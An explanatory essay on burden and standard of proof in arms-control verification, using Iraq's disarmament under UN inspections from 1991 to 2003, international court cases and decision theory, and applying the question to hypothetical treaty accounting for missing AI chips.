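# Burden of proof and proving a negative in disarmament verification: Iraq's weapons and missing AI chips

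## Iraq's disarmament and the question it left

Disarmament verification means checking whether a state has given up weapons it is not allowed to keep. Inspectors visit sites, count and sample what they find, read records and interview the people who ran the weapons programmes. They compare the results with the state's declaration, its formal account of what it holds, made, used or destroyed. This is fairly simple while the weapons still exist, because inspectors can count them and watch their destruction. It is much harder when the state says the weapons are already gone. Inspectors must then check a negative claim, that something does not exist or did not happen, and much of the evidence may have disappeared with the weapons. The burden of proof is the rule that determines which side bears the consequences if inspectors cannot settle the matter.

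Iraq made a claim of this kind to the United Nations from 1991 to 2003. The same problem may arise with the chips used to train artificial intelligence, if states ever agree to account for them.

### The ceasefire and its terms

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove its army out early the next year. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, passed on 3 April 1991 by twelve votes to one with two abstentions, set the terms of the formal ceasefire. Iraq had to give up all chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, along with the factories and laboratories used to develop and make them. It also had to renounce nuclear weapons and hand over any material usable in one. It had fifteen days to declare what it had and where. Destruction would follow under international supervision. An embargo on Iraqi exports, mainly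 oil, would last until the Council agreed that Iraq had done everything required.

The Council set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. It assigned the nuclear checks to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already verified nuclear material around the world. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) points out that no international system of on-site inspection existed in 1991 for any of UNSCOM's three fields, so UNSCOM had almost no model to follow. Under an exchange of letters with Iraq in May 1991, inspectors could go anywhere without notice, including to sites that Iraq had not declared, and could take samples, copy records and conduct interviews. The IAEA made its first inspection that month, and UNSCOM followed in June.

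### The secret destruction of 1991

Iraq's early declarations left out a large part of its weapons. In March 1992 it admitted this to UNSCOM, but said it had secretly destroyed the undeclared weapons in the summer of 1991. UNSCOM (1998) described the episode in a briefing text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). Iraq had declared 48 operational missiles and withheld 85, two-thirds of its operational force. It had also withheld more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons, whose existence it denied until 1995.

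Iraq's unilateral destruction of weapons, carried out without inspectors present, broke the terms of the ceasefire and did lasting damage to the evidence. Iraqi teams blew up missiles and warheads and buried the pieces in the desert, and they melted down other items. In a November 1997 letter to the Security Council, Iraq wrote that "no written and no visual records were kept", since it had not expected to have to prove the destruction to anybody. Iraq did produce some documents about the destruction, which was not quite consistent with this claim, but UNSCOM found them of limited use and sometimes wrong.

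One such document concerned fifteen "special" missile warheads (built for chemical or biological agents). It recorded their arrival at Nibai on the evening of 8 July 1991 and their destruction there the next day. UNSCOM's aerial photographs of Nibai from 9 July showed no warheads and no destruction. At Bismayah, Iraqi officials led inspectors to the spots where they said they had destroyed missile launchers in July 1991. Aerial photographs again showed no activity at that time, and only then did Iraq change the date to October. By UNSCOM's account, Iraq had also planted, moved and removed pieces of wreckage at some of the sites. UNSCOM acknowledged in the same briefing that other parts of Iraq's account turned out to be correct. Inspectors therefore had to reconstruct a real destruction campaign from real wreckage and the account of a government that had lied about the details.

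### UNSCOM's work and its end

UNSCOM still destroyed a great many weapons. By March 1994, according to *Chemical warfare agents destroyed, Special Commission reports* (1994), its teams had destroyed nearly 28,000 chemical munitions, about 400,000 litres of sulphur mustard (a blistering agent, also called mustard gas) and nearly 83,000 litres of nerve agents. Iraq had declared these stocks or inspectors had recovered them, and the difficulty lay with the rest.

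In August 1995 Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, fled the country. Iraq wanted to appear forthcoming before he could talk, so it handed over a large store of documents that it had kept at a chicken farm. UNSCOM's retrospective report of January 1999, sent to the Council with the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), treats this as the dividing line in UNSCOM's history. The documents showed that Iraq had substantially misled the inspectors for four years. UNSCOM had to revise favourable conclusions that it had already sent to the Council, most of which it had reached by taking Iraqi declarations at face value. From then on it wanted physical remains or documents for each claim, and it began to investigate the destruction of 1991 by digging up fragments,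 sending samples to laboratories and interviewing the people involved.

The nuclear inspections went better. Iraq at first falsely denied having any nuclear material, although the IAEA had for years been monitoring the enriched uranium in one of its research reactors. Over about seven years, the agency worked out what the programme had involved. Forden (2018), in *Designing Denuclearization Regimes*, quotes its conclusion that the inspections had "yielded a technically coherent picture" of the clandestine programme, with no sign that Iraq had succeeded in building a weapon. A coherent picture means that the findings fitted together and nothing important contradicted them, which is less than a full accounting.

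UNSCOM could not say the same about missiles, chemical weapons or biological weapons. When its work ended, it still had not accounted for more than 500 tonnes of missile propellant, which Iraq said it had destroyed but for which it supplied no inventory. Seven Iraqi-built missiles, of which no fragments had been found, and 550 mustard-filled artillery shells that Iraq declared "lost" soon after the war were also unresolved. UNSCOM did not attempt a balance for biological weapons because it did not trust the figures for how much Iraq had made or destroyed.

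By then Iraq and UNSCOM disagreed about who had to prove what, as well as about the facts. In August 1998 Iraq said that UNSCOM must either show that Iraq still held banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM replied that Iraq had a duty to disclose and the inspectors had a duty to verify. Cooperation broke down over the following months. In December the inspectors left, and shortly afterwards American and British forces began four days of missile attacks. Iraq then announced that UNSCOM could not come back, as the news agency IPS reported in *Disarmament Report Gives Push to Monitoring Work* (1999).

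### The return of inspectors and the invasion

A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which took over its duties and archives. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had earlier led the IAEA, became its executive chairman. For almost three years UNMOVIC had no access to Iraq. *Disarming Saddam*, the Arms Control Association's chronology of the final months before the war, records that Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors on 16 September 2002, as the United States openly prepared for war. On 8 November the Council adopted resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and required a new declaration of all its weapons programmes. Inspections resumed on 27 November.

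Iraq delivered its 11,807-page declaration on 7 December, and on 19 December UNMOVIC and the IAEA told the Council that it contained little new information. Inspectors had much better access to sites than in the 1990s. By its own count, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which had never been inspected before. The often-cited figure of more than 900 inspections includes those of the IAEA. UNMOVIC found a few empty chemical warheads, apparently made before 1990. It also ruled that a newer missile, the Al Samoud II, violated the limits on Iraq and had to be destroyed. Iraq had destroyed many but not all of these missiles when inspections ended. The IAEA reported on 7 March 2003 that it had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme. Kelley (2023), a former IAEA inspector in Iraq, goes further in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, arguing that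 by 2003 the agency had thoroughly documented the absence of any nuclear programme.

The position was less clear for chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors were not finding any, but they were also not receiving the records, remains or explanations that would have settled the old questions. The United States, Britain and Spain argued that Iraq had wasted its final opportunity, while France and Russia wanted more inspections, and they did not reach agreement. On 17 March the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, announced that the inspectors would withdraw, and they left the next day. On 19 March, the day the invasion began, the Council received UNMOVIC's list of key remaining disarmament tasks, which was meant to guide months of further work.

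### What investigators found afterwards

The Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion. Unlike the UN inspectors before it, the group could detain Iraqi scientists and officials, question them at length, and read captured government files. Its main report is dated 30 September 2004 and became public in early October. Charles Duelfer, the CIA's special adviser to the group, presented the findings to the US Senate on 6 October. *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*, an Arms Control Association article, reported that they contradicted what Washington had asserted before the war.

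In its key findings, which open with the chapter *Regime Strategic Intent*, the group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It found no credible signs that Iraq had made chemical munitions since then, and no evidence that it had kept Scud-type missiles after 1991. The group was less certain about biological weapons. Iraq appeared to have destroyed the weapons in 1991 and 1992 and had "probably" destroyed its remaining bulk agent, but the group lacked the evidence to document complete destruction. It judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132 of the 157 biological bombs it had declared, and said that fragments of up to 25 more might still be undiscovered. An Iraqi official had also kept some seed cultures for biological agents until 2003.

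The Iraq Survey Group did recover a small number of old chemical munitions in 2004, which had escaped the destruction of 1991 or survived it damaged, and it expected that more might appear. RFE/RL reported that Duelfer told the senators some questions about retained stocks had no definitive answer, but "it's my judgment that retained stocks do not exist". The group also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to rebuild his weapons capability once sanctions were gone.

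The Council formally closed the matter only in June 2007, four years after the invasion, when it ended the mandates of UNMOVIC and of the IAEA's Iraq office. By then Iraq had a different government and was open to search. The United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007) records the last briefing by UNMOVIC's acting chairman, Demetrius Perricos. He told the members that a "residue of uncertainty" remained and that it was up to them whether to accept it. Russia abstained, partly because UNMOVIC had never certified that Iraq was disarmed.

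### The puzzle

By the time inspectors returned in 2002, Iraq's central claim, that it had no banned weapons left, was true apart from the Al Samoud missiles and some remnants. But Iraq never managed to prove this to the satisfaction of the people who had to judge it, including governments that did not want war. In a memorandum of 24 February 2003, France and Russia wrote that there was "no evidence" that Iraq possessed such weapons, but also that its cooperation was not "yet fully satisfactory", and they wanted inspections to continue.

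Iraq's true claim to have disarmed was hard to accept partly because Iraq also made false ones. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraqi officials knowingly gave the UN false information about the disposal of biological agent until the war, although the agent itself was probably long gone. The lack of physical evidence was also a problem. A state that blows up and buries a missile without recording it has little evidence to show, and a state hiding a missile can tell the same story. Inspectors have to decide how to treat such a claim, and so does a council that must choose whether to lift sanctions or go to war.

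### Why AI chips raise the same question

An AI chip is a processor designed to carry out large numbers of calculations in parallel, which make up most of the work of training and running a modern AI model. Analysts often express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a familiar AI chip. Developers of the most advanced models use tens of thousands of these chips in data centres. Chips are an attractive target for governments that might one day want to limit dangerous AI development by treaty, because chips, unlike models, are physical objects. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey of how such a treaty could work, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips rather than hunting for secret data centres. They argue that covert data centres may be hard to detect and that a developer may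 be able to spread one training run across many small sites, whereas the supply chain that produces the chips is narrow enough to monitor.

Under their scheme, the parties first establish where the chips are, through declarations and physical inspection or by monitoring fabrication plants as new chips come out. They then keep the chips under watch, with inspectors and security cameras in data centres or, if the technology matures, with hardware that can prove a chip's location remotely. Suppose a country has received 100,000 chips, and inspectors can find 97,000 and have watched another 2,000 being destroyed. The remaining 1,000 are unaccounted for, meaning that they are known to have existed but there is no accepted evidence of what happened to them. The government may say that they burned in a fire, that a contractor scrapped them after they failed, or that it does not know. Any of these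 could be true, but the chips could also be running in a building that no inspector has visited.

No international agreement to account for AI chips was in force in October 2026, and rules for handling missing chips exist only as proposals. A treaty body that monitored fabrication plants from the start would know how many chips had left them, whereas UNSCOM often had to start from totals that Iraq had declared and nobody had independently verified. The treaty body would still need a way to decide whether to accept a government's account of any chips that later went missing.

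## Burden of proof, standard of proof and presumption

Courts often have to decide cases in which nobody can establish what happened, and lawyers have separate rules for the different parts of that problem. Suppose a merchant leaves 100 crates of copper wire with a warehouse keeper, who gives him a receipt. When the merchant returns, he finds only 90. The keeper says the other ten burned in a fire. The merchant suspects that the keeper sold them or moved them to another building, and sues for their value. Assume that the keeper owes nothing for crates lost in an accidental fire, but owes the full price if he kept or sold them.

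The burden of proof determines which side loses if the judge has heard all the evidence and still cannot tell what happened. The standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be before the judge accepts a claim. A presumption is something the judge treats as true until someone brings enough evidence against it. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997), an economic analysis of these rules, gives the example that courts presume a person is dead after seven years of unexplained absence from home.

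In an American civil trial the usual standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. An intermediate standard requires "clear and convincing" evidence, which some lawyers loosely equate with a probability of 75 percent, according to Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012). Civil-law systems, the norm in continental Europe, leave fact-finding largely to the judge's discretion, according to *Economics of Evidence and Proof*, and Kaplow notes that they have no clearly distinct standards for criminal and other cases.

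The burden matters more as the standard rises. Suppose the judge puts the chance of a fire at 60 percent. Under the preponderance standard, the keeper wins no matter who bears the burden. The burden would decide the case only if the two stories seemed exactly equally likely. Under a 75 percent standard, neither man can prove his story, so the one who bears the burden loses.

### Producing evidence and persuading the judge

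Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to bring forward evidence, and a party that fails to do so loses by default. The burden of persuasion, which is the burden of proof as defined above, determines who loses if the judge remains undecided after weighing the evidence. Writers use the term inconsistently. Hay and Spier use it for the burden of production, while Kaplow's article is mainly about how strong the evidence has to be.

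The burden of production can shift between the parties during a trial, while the burden of persuasion stays with the same party. The merchant starts with both. He shows his receipt for 100 crates and a count of 90. Courts often presume that a keeper's negligence caused any damage to goods in his care, and this court applies a similar presumption to missing goods. The keeper must now produce evidence, or the merchant wins. He brings photographs of a burned storeroom and a report from the fire brigade.

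The outcome then depends on the kind of presumption. Under the American federal rule, *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* in the U.S. Code, a presumption shifts only the burden of production. The merchant still has to persuade the judge, and he loses if the photographs and the report leave the evidence evenly balanced. Under other legal rules, a presumption also shifts the burden of persuasion, and the keeper would lose on the same evidence.

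This distinction may explain part of the quarrel between Iraq and UNSCOM in August 1998. Iraq wanted the inspectors to carry the burden of persuasion. UNSCOM replied that Iraq had a duty to disclose, which is closer to a burden of production. Iraq could have had that duty even if the inspectors carried the burden of persuasion, so the reply did not settle what should happen if Iraq disclosed all it could and doubt remained.

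### How international courts handle missing evidence

In international courts, the party asserting a fact must generally prove it. This is difficult for a state when the evidence it needs is in another state's territory. The International Court of Justice dealt with that difficulty in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters on 22 October 1946, with loss of life, and a sweep of the channel three weeks later found a newly laid minefield. Britain argued that Albania had laid the mines, had connived with Yugoslavia to have them laid, or had at least known about them.

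Britain offered no evidence that Albania had laid the mines itself, and the judges did not consider the idea further. Britain's evidence that Yugoslavia had laid them came from a witness who said he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships. The judges held that such a serious charge against a state required more certainty than his testimony provided. The remaining question was what Albania had known.

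The International Court of Justice held that a state's control over its territory "neither involves prima facie responsibility nor shifts the burden of proof". Albania did not have to prove its ignorance merely because the mines were in its waters. But a state in Albania's position may have to explain itself, and it cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. Because the state's exclusive control often prevents the victim from obtaining direct proof, the victim may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. The burden of persuasion therefore stayed with Britain and the standard of proof stayed high, but the judges were less strict about the kind of evidence that could meet it.

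Britain used two groups of facts to prove that Albania knew about the mines in the Corfu Channel. The first concerned Albania's conduct: it had watched the channel closely since at least May 1946 and had fired towards foreign ships. After the minefield was discovered, Albania protested against the British minesweeping but not against the mines, and it opened no investigation. The second group concerned whether lookouts could have noticed the minelaying. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and the court's experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area. The experts also ran a test on a moonless night with a blacked-out motor vessel, which observers on the coast could see and hear. The judges concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

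In *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010), the International Court of Justice considered a party that, unlike Britain in *Corfu Channel*, had to prove that something had not happened. Guinea brought the case on behalf of a Guinean businessman whom Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had detained in November 1995 and expelled the following January. Guinea complained, among other things, that officials had denied him procedural guarantees to which he was entitled.

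The judges repeated the general rule but said it was not absolute, because the burden depends on the type of fact at issue. As a rule, a court cannot require a claimant to prove that an official never did something. A public authority that followed the proper procedure can usually prove this with its own documents. But the judges did not treat every missing document as proof of a breach, since it also matters whether the duty normally leaves a written record and how much time has passed. They concluded that for facts of this kind, "neither party is alone in bearing the burden of proof".

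The judges then applied this to both sides. Congo claimed to have released Diallo after two days and rearrested him in January. The file contained a committal note dated 5 November and a release document dated 10 January, but Congo could not produce any document showing a release and rearrest between those dates. The judges found that he had been detained for all 66 days. Guinea claimed a further arrest on 14 January, but had no evidence and had earlier given the date as 17 January. The judges rejected that claim and accepted only the detention that Congo admitted, from 25 January.

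*Diallo* is the closer of the two cases to Iraq's position, because a state that says it has destroyed its missiles is the party most likely to have records of their destruction. The same reasoning would require a judge to ask whether an army normally documents such an operation and how much time had passed before anyone asked for the records.

### Why a Security Council demand is not a lawsuit

In a lawsuit, the accuser normally has to prove the accusation, but the Security Council started from Iraq's obligation to disarm, which applied even if nobody could identify a particular hidden missile.

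A court must also give judgment at the end of a trial, so it needs a rule for cases that remain unclear. The Security Council can leave a question open for as long as its members like, and the sanctions on Iraq stayed in force while it did. Its members are governments with their own interests, and they can vote without agreeing on a standard of proof. A permanent member can veto a resolution even if every other member finds the evidence convincing.

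The Council also gathered evidence itself, which common-law judges generally do not do. Hay and Spier compare a system in which the parties bring the evidence with an inquisitorial one, in which the court investigates. In a purely inquisitorial system nobody bears a burden of production, although the court still needs a standard of proof. The Council combined the two systems by sending inspectors and requiring declarations. Hay and Spier's comparison suggests why it would not want to rely on inspectors alone. A party that knows what the evidence shows will present it only when it helps its case, whereas an investigator has to search either way. Making the party produce the evidence therefore costs less, unless the investigator can search much more cheaply. Iraq already knew where it had blown up its missiles, whereas UNSCOM had to dig to find them.

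### Where the burden should lie

Hay and Spier turn this into a general rule for assigning the burden of production. They assume that evidence exists that would settle the matter, that both sides know what it shows, and that presenting it costs money. If the merchant has the burden, he presents the evidence only when it shows that the keeper kept or sold the crates. The keeper presents nothing, since he wins if the merchant stays silent. If the keeper has the burden, the roles are reversed. Let $q$ be the probability that the keeper kept or sold the crates. The expected cost of the trial is lower with the burden on the merchant when

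$$q \times \text{merchant's cost} < (1 - q) \times \text{keeper's cost}.$$

Suppose the judge thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the keeper is lying. Tracing buyers and searching other buildings would cost the merchant $5,000, while obtaining the fire brigade's report would cost the keeper $200. The expected cost is $1,000 if the merchant bears the burden of proof and $160 if the keeper does, so the keeper should bear it, even though he is probably honest. Similar reasoning explains why a debtor who says he has paid must prove it, since he can easily keep a receipt, and why American taxpayers bear the burden in disputes with the tax authority about their income.

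If wrongdoing is rare, the accuser may need to keep the burden even when the accuser's costs are higher. In Hay and Spier's example, 90 percent of people obey the law and the accuser's costs are 50 percent higher than the defendant's. The accuser should then keep the burden unless the known facts are more than six times as likely under wrongdoing as under innocence. A surgical instrument left inside a patient might meet that threshold, because careful surgeons almost never leave one there, but an unsuccessful operation would not, because operations often fail even when the surgeon is careful.

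This argument depends heavily on the assumption that evidence exists and is cheap to present. If the assumption holds, an honest keeper who bears the burden can always discharge it, and the choice of rule affects only the cost of the trial. If the fire also destroyed the records, an honest keeper and a thief are equally unable to produce them, and whoever bears the burden loses. The rule then decides who wins, and can no longer be justified by the low cost of presenting evidence.

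Another economic argument assigns the burden to the opposite party. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, treats litigation as a way of influencing how people behave before any dispute arises. He finds that a dispute about one party's conduct has the greatest effect on incentives when the other party bears the burden. In the warehouse case, the merchant would bear it. Sanchirico reaches a different result from Hay and Spier because he wants to improve the conduct that leads to trials, while they want to make trials cheaper.

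### The cost of each error

None of this determines how sure the judge must be. One way to decide is to compare the harm from the two possible mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the keeper still has the crates. If the judge treats them as retained, he is wrong with probability $1 - p$, and the mistake costs $C_{\text{false}}$, the cost of a false accusation. If he treats them as burned, he is wrong with probability $p$, and the mistake costs $C_{\text{missed}}$, the cost of a missed violation. Treating them as retained has the lower expected cost when

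$$(1 - p) \times C_{\text{false}} < p \times C_{\text{missed}}.$$

Adding $p \times C_{\text{false}}$ to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{missed}}}.$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, which is the preponderance standard. If a missed violation is nine times as bad as a false accusation, the threshold is 10 percent. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed violation, it is 90 percent. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the keeper still has the crates. If the crates hold copper wire and the keeper faces ruin, 30 percent is far too low to act on. It may be enough if the crates hold explosives and the judge only has to order a search of the keeper's other building. The threshold depends on what the authorities will do with the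 finding, so the same evidence can justify a search without justifying a punishment.

The threshold of proof depends only on the ratio of the harms from the two kinds of mistake. If a case is so serious that both mistakes become ten times as harmful, the threshold stays the same. Kaplow uses this point against the common view that high stakes call for stricter proof.

Legal philosophers still defend this kind of calculation for criminal trials. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, argues that judges should minimise the expected "justice costs" of their verdicts, and derives from this how confident a judge must be before convicting. Many people read a similar threshold into the English jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad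 as a wrongful acquittal, the formula gives 10/11, or about 91 percent. But the remark can also describe the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, which DeKay's *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) distinguishes from a standard of proof. The number of mistakes depends on which cases come to trial, so a court that requires 91 percent certainty will convict very few innocent people if the evidence in almost every case is overwhelming.

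Kaplow has a deeper objection to judging a legal system by the accuracy of its verdicts. He imagines a town in which the police hand out parking tickets at random and a court decides each one by tossing a coin. Since paying the meter offers no protection, nobody pays. Every ticket therefore goes to someone who has broken the rule, and the court never punishes an innocent driver, but the system deters nobody. For rules meant to shape behaviour, Kaplow would set the threshold by weighing how much wrongdoing it deters against how much harmless activity it discourages. If keepers had to pay whenever they could not prove a fire, they would probably keep better records, but some honest ones might stop storing other people's goods.

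He accepts a calculation much like the one above for decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a power plant. The licensing authority wants to know whether the applicant will cause harm and how bad each mistake would be. Disarmament partly fits this category, because the Council needed to know whether Iraq was still dangerous. It also partly fits the category of rules that shape behaviour, because a government that knows it will have to prove it destroyed its weapons has a reason to film the destruction.

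### Whose costs count

The formula requires a single figure for the harm of each error, and states disagree about those figures. A country within range of the missing missiles may think a missed violation nine times as bad as a false accusation, while a country that fears a needless war may think the reverse. Even if both accepted an inspector's estimate that a violation was 30 percent likely, they would vote differently, because the first country's threshold is 10 percent and the second's is 90 percent. Further inspections would make them agree only if the estimate fell below 10 percent or rose above 90 percent. When governments disagree in public, it is also hard to tell whether they differ about the probability or the harms, and a government that has already decided how to vote can adjust either figure to justify its vote.

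The accused state would suffer most of the harm from a false accusation, so it has good reason to rate that harm highly, and other governments can reasonably suspect it of exaggerating. No court can rule on how much harm a missed weapon would do to a neighbour. States could agree on the thresholds in a treaty before any item goes missing, when none of them knows for certain whether it will later be accused. But a state that expects to hold many of the controlled items would already have a fair idea of its chances of being accused, and would press for a high threshold from the start.

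## What resolutions 687 and 1441 required of Iraq

The Security Council never specified how sure it had to be that Iraq's weapons were gone, including in the four resolutions that matter most here, adopted between 1991 and 2002. The Council gave Iraq a long list of duties, and it made doubt count against Iraq in one decision, whether to lift the export embargo. It never wrote that Iraq had to prove the absence of weapons, although people often claim that the resolutions put the burden of proof on Iraq. Council members disagreed about what doubt should mean for a decision to use force.

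### Duties to declare and hand over

When the Council adopted resolution 687 in April 1991, it seems to have expected a quick handover rather than a dispute about missing weapons. Iraq had 15 days to declare the "locations, amounts and types" of its banned items, and the Secretary-General had 45 days to draw up an inspection plan. Once the Council approved the plan, Iraq had another 45 days to surrender or destroy its chemical, biological and missile holdings.

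The disarmament procedure depended on the type of weapon. Iraq had to hand over its chemical and biological weapons to UNSCOM, which would destroy them, remove them or make them harmless. It had to destroy its missiles and launchers itself under UNSCOM's supervision, and to place any material usable in a nuclear weapon under the exclusive control of the IAEA. Iraq could not complete any of these procedures without the inspectors.

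Iraq's secret destruction of weapons that summer therefore created a problem that the UN Security Council had not planned for. Under paragraph 22, the embargo on Iraqi exports would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had "completed all actions" in paragraphs 8 to 13. Those actions included destruction under international supervision, which was no longer possible for the weapons Iraq had already destroyed. On a strict reading, Iraq could never comply, even if it had destroyed everything. UNSCOM took a more practical view and looked for evidence of what Iraq had destroyed, but resolution 687 gave no guidance on how much evidence would be enough.

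Resolution 687 mostly required Iraq to take specific actions, such as submitting a declaration of its weapons, handing them over, accepting their destruction, and undertaking not to acquire new ones. It does not use the word "prove" or require Iraq to demonstrate that nothing is left. The closest it comes is a line in the preamble about the "need to be assured of Iraq's peaceful intentions". The Council also did not mean to rely on Iraq's declaration alone. UNSCOM could add any location to the list of places to inspect, so the search for undeclared weapons was partly the inspectors' job from the start.

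### Why doubt kept the embargo in place

Paragraph 22 had no end date. The Council promised to review the embargo regularly, starting after 120 days, but the embargo stayed in place if a review ended in disagreement. "Council agreement" most naturally means a formal decision. Under the UN Charter, a decision of this kind needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia). A single permanent member could therefore keep the embargo in place indefinitely.

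Suppose the five permanent members would need to be 60, 70, 75, 90 and 98 percent sure that Iraq had complied before they voted to lift the embargo. If they all accepted an estimate of 92 percent, four of them would vote to lift it and the fifth could stop them. With $p$ as the probability that Iraq has complied and $c_1$ to $c_5$ as the levels of confidence that the permanent members require, the embargo can end only if

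$$p \geq \max(c_1, c_2, c_3, c_4, c_5).$$

The Council had not written down a standard of proof, but its voting rule meant that the strictest permanent member's standard applied in practice.

With slightly different wording, doubt about the same missiles would have favoured Iraq. If the embargo had been due to expire after a year unless the Council renewed it, a single permanent member could have ended it by vetoing the renewal. Paragraph 22 therefore had much the same effect as placing a burden of persuasion on Iraq, because the embargo continued if the Council remained undecided.

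Council members argued about this arrangement on the day they adopted it, as the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Eighty-First Meeting* (1991) shows. The American ambassador, Thomas Pickering, defended the link between sanctions and disarmament as an incentive for Iraq to comply quickly. India wanted all non-military sanctions to end as soon as Iraq accepted the resolution. China voted in favour but complained of unnecessary restrictions on lifting the economic sanctions. Cuba, which cast the only vote against, argued that the Council had imposed the sanctions to get Iraq out of Kuwait and had no grounds for keeping them once Iraq had left. Iraq's ambassador objected to the disarmament terms mainly because they applied to Iraq alone, while Israel and others in the region kept similar weapons.

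A member could also withhold its agreement for reasons that had little to do with missing weapons, which a judge applying a burden of proof is not supposed to do. At the same meeting, the British ambassador, David Hannay, told the Council that his government thought Iraq could not rejoin the community of civilised nations while Saddam Hussein was in power. He did not threaten to veto lifting the embargo, but hearing this from a permanent member gave Iraq's government some reason to doubt that full proof of disarmament would be enough.

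### From an inventory to full disclosure

Resolution 687 required Iraq to list the banned items that existed, so a state with none left could in principle have submitted an empty list. The Council ruled this out on 15 August 1991 in *Security Council resolution 707 (1991)*, which condemned Iraq's violations and demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" of all aspects of its weapons programmes and of everything it held. Iraq now had to explain what it had done in those programmes as well as what it still possessed.

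In resolution 707, the Council also demanded that Iraq stop moving or destroying material connected with its weapons programmes unless it first notified UNSCOM and obtained its consent. Iraq had already carried out most of that summer's secret destruction by then. The demand may still have applied to the missile launchers at Bismayah, because Iraq later revised the date of their destruction to October 1991, after the demand took effect. If that date is correct, Iraq's revised account amounted to an admission that it had broken two resolutions rather than one.

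Resolution 707 comes closest of the Council's texts to imposing a duty to account for missing weapons, but it is still a duty to produce information. A state that withholds records it has kept plainly breaches that duty. The Council did not address the harder case of a state that has no records to give. It could have presumed that any item Iraq failed to account for still existed, but it did not do so in this resolution or in the other three.

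### Cooperation as the test

The Council changed the test when it replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in resolution 1284. It adopted the resolution on 17 December 1999 by eleven votes to none, with four abstentions, including three permanent members, China, France and Russia. The United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* reproduces much of the text and summarizes the debate. In the preamble the Council acknowledged Iraq's progress but noted that "the conditions do not exist" for lifting the prohibitions of resolution 687. Partial compliance did not count under paragraph 22.

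As an intermediate step, the Council intended to suspend the economic sanctions, subject to measures to keep banned goods out, if UNMOVIC and the IAEA reported that Iraq had cooperated "in all respects" for 120 days. Inspectors can observe directly whether officials open doors and answer questions, but the absence of weapons is much harder to observe. A state that had no weapons left, and no records to prove it, therefore had a better chance of passing this test than the old one.

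The Council also required UNMOVIC and the IAEA to submit a list of key remaining disarmament tasks for its approval, with what Iraq had to do for each task "clearly defined and precise". Resolution 687 had given inspectors no such duty. If the inspectors had to specify what was missing, Iraq would no longer face an open-ended demand to prove that nothing banned remained anywhere. But UNMOVIC's list reached the Council only on the day the invasion began, so Iraq never had an approved list to work through.

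Doubt still counted against Iraq under resolution 1284. A suspension of sanctions would lapse after 120 days unless the Council renewed it, so one permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing the renewal. An adverse report from the head of UNMOVIC or the IAEA would end the suspension sooner. China wanted the suspension to be automatic if the inspectors reported favourably, and its representative asked why Iraq would cooperate if it saw no prospect of relief. France complained that the criteria for suspending and lifting the sanctions were ambiguous. But the American representative told the Council that after years of obstructing inspectors, Iraq could expect "no benefit of the doubt".

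Iraq did not accept the offer, which may have been worth less to it than a similar one would have been in 1991. Iraq was already selling oil under the UN's oil-for-food programme to pay for humanitarian goods, through an account the UN controlled. The Council removed the ceiling on those sales in the same resolution.

### The final opportunity

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1441 (2002)* on 8 November 2002. In it, the Council found that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations. A material breach is a violation serious enough to defeat the purpose of an agreement. The Council based this finding on Iraq's conduct, in particular its failure to cooperate with inspectors and to complete the actions required by resolution 687. The preamble refers to a threat from the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, but the Council did not find in the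 resolution that Iraq possessed a particular weapon in 2002.

In paragraph 2 the Council gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply", to bring its disarmament to "full and verified completion". Iraq had 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its weapons programmes and any weapons it held. It also had to declare chemical, biological and nuclear work that it said was unrelated to weapons.

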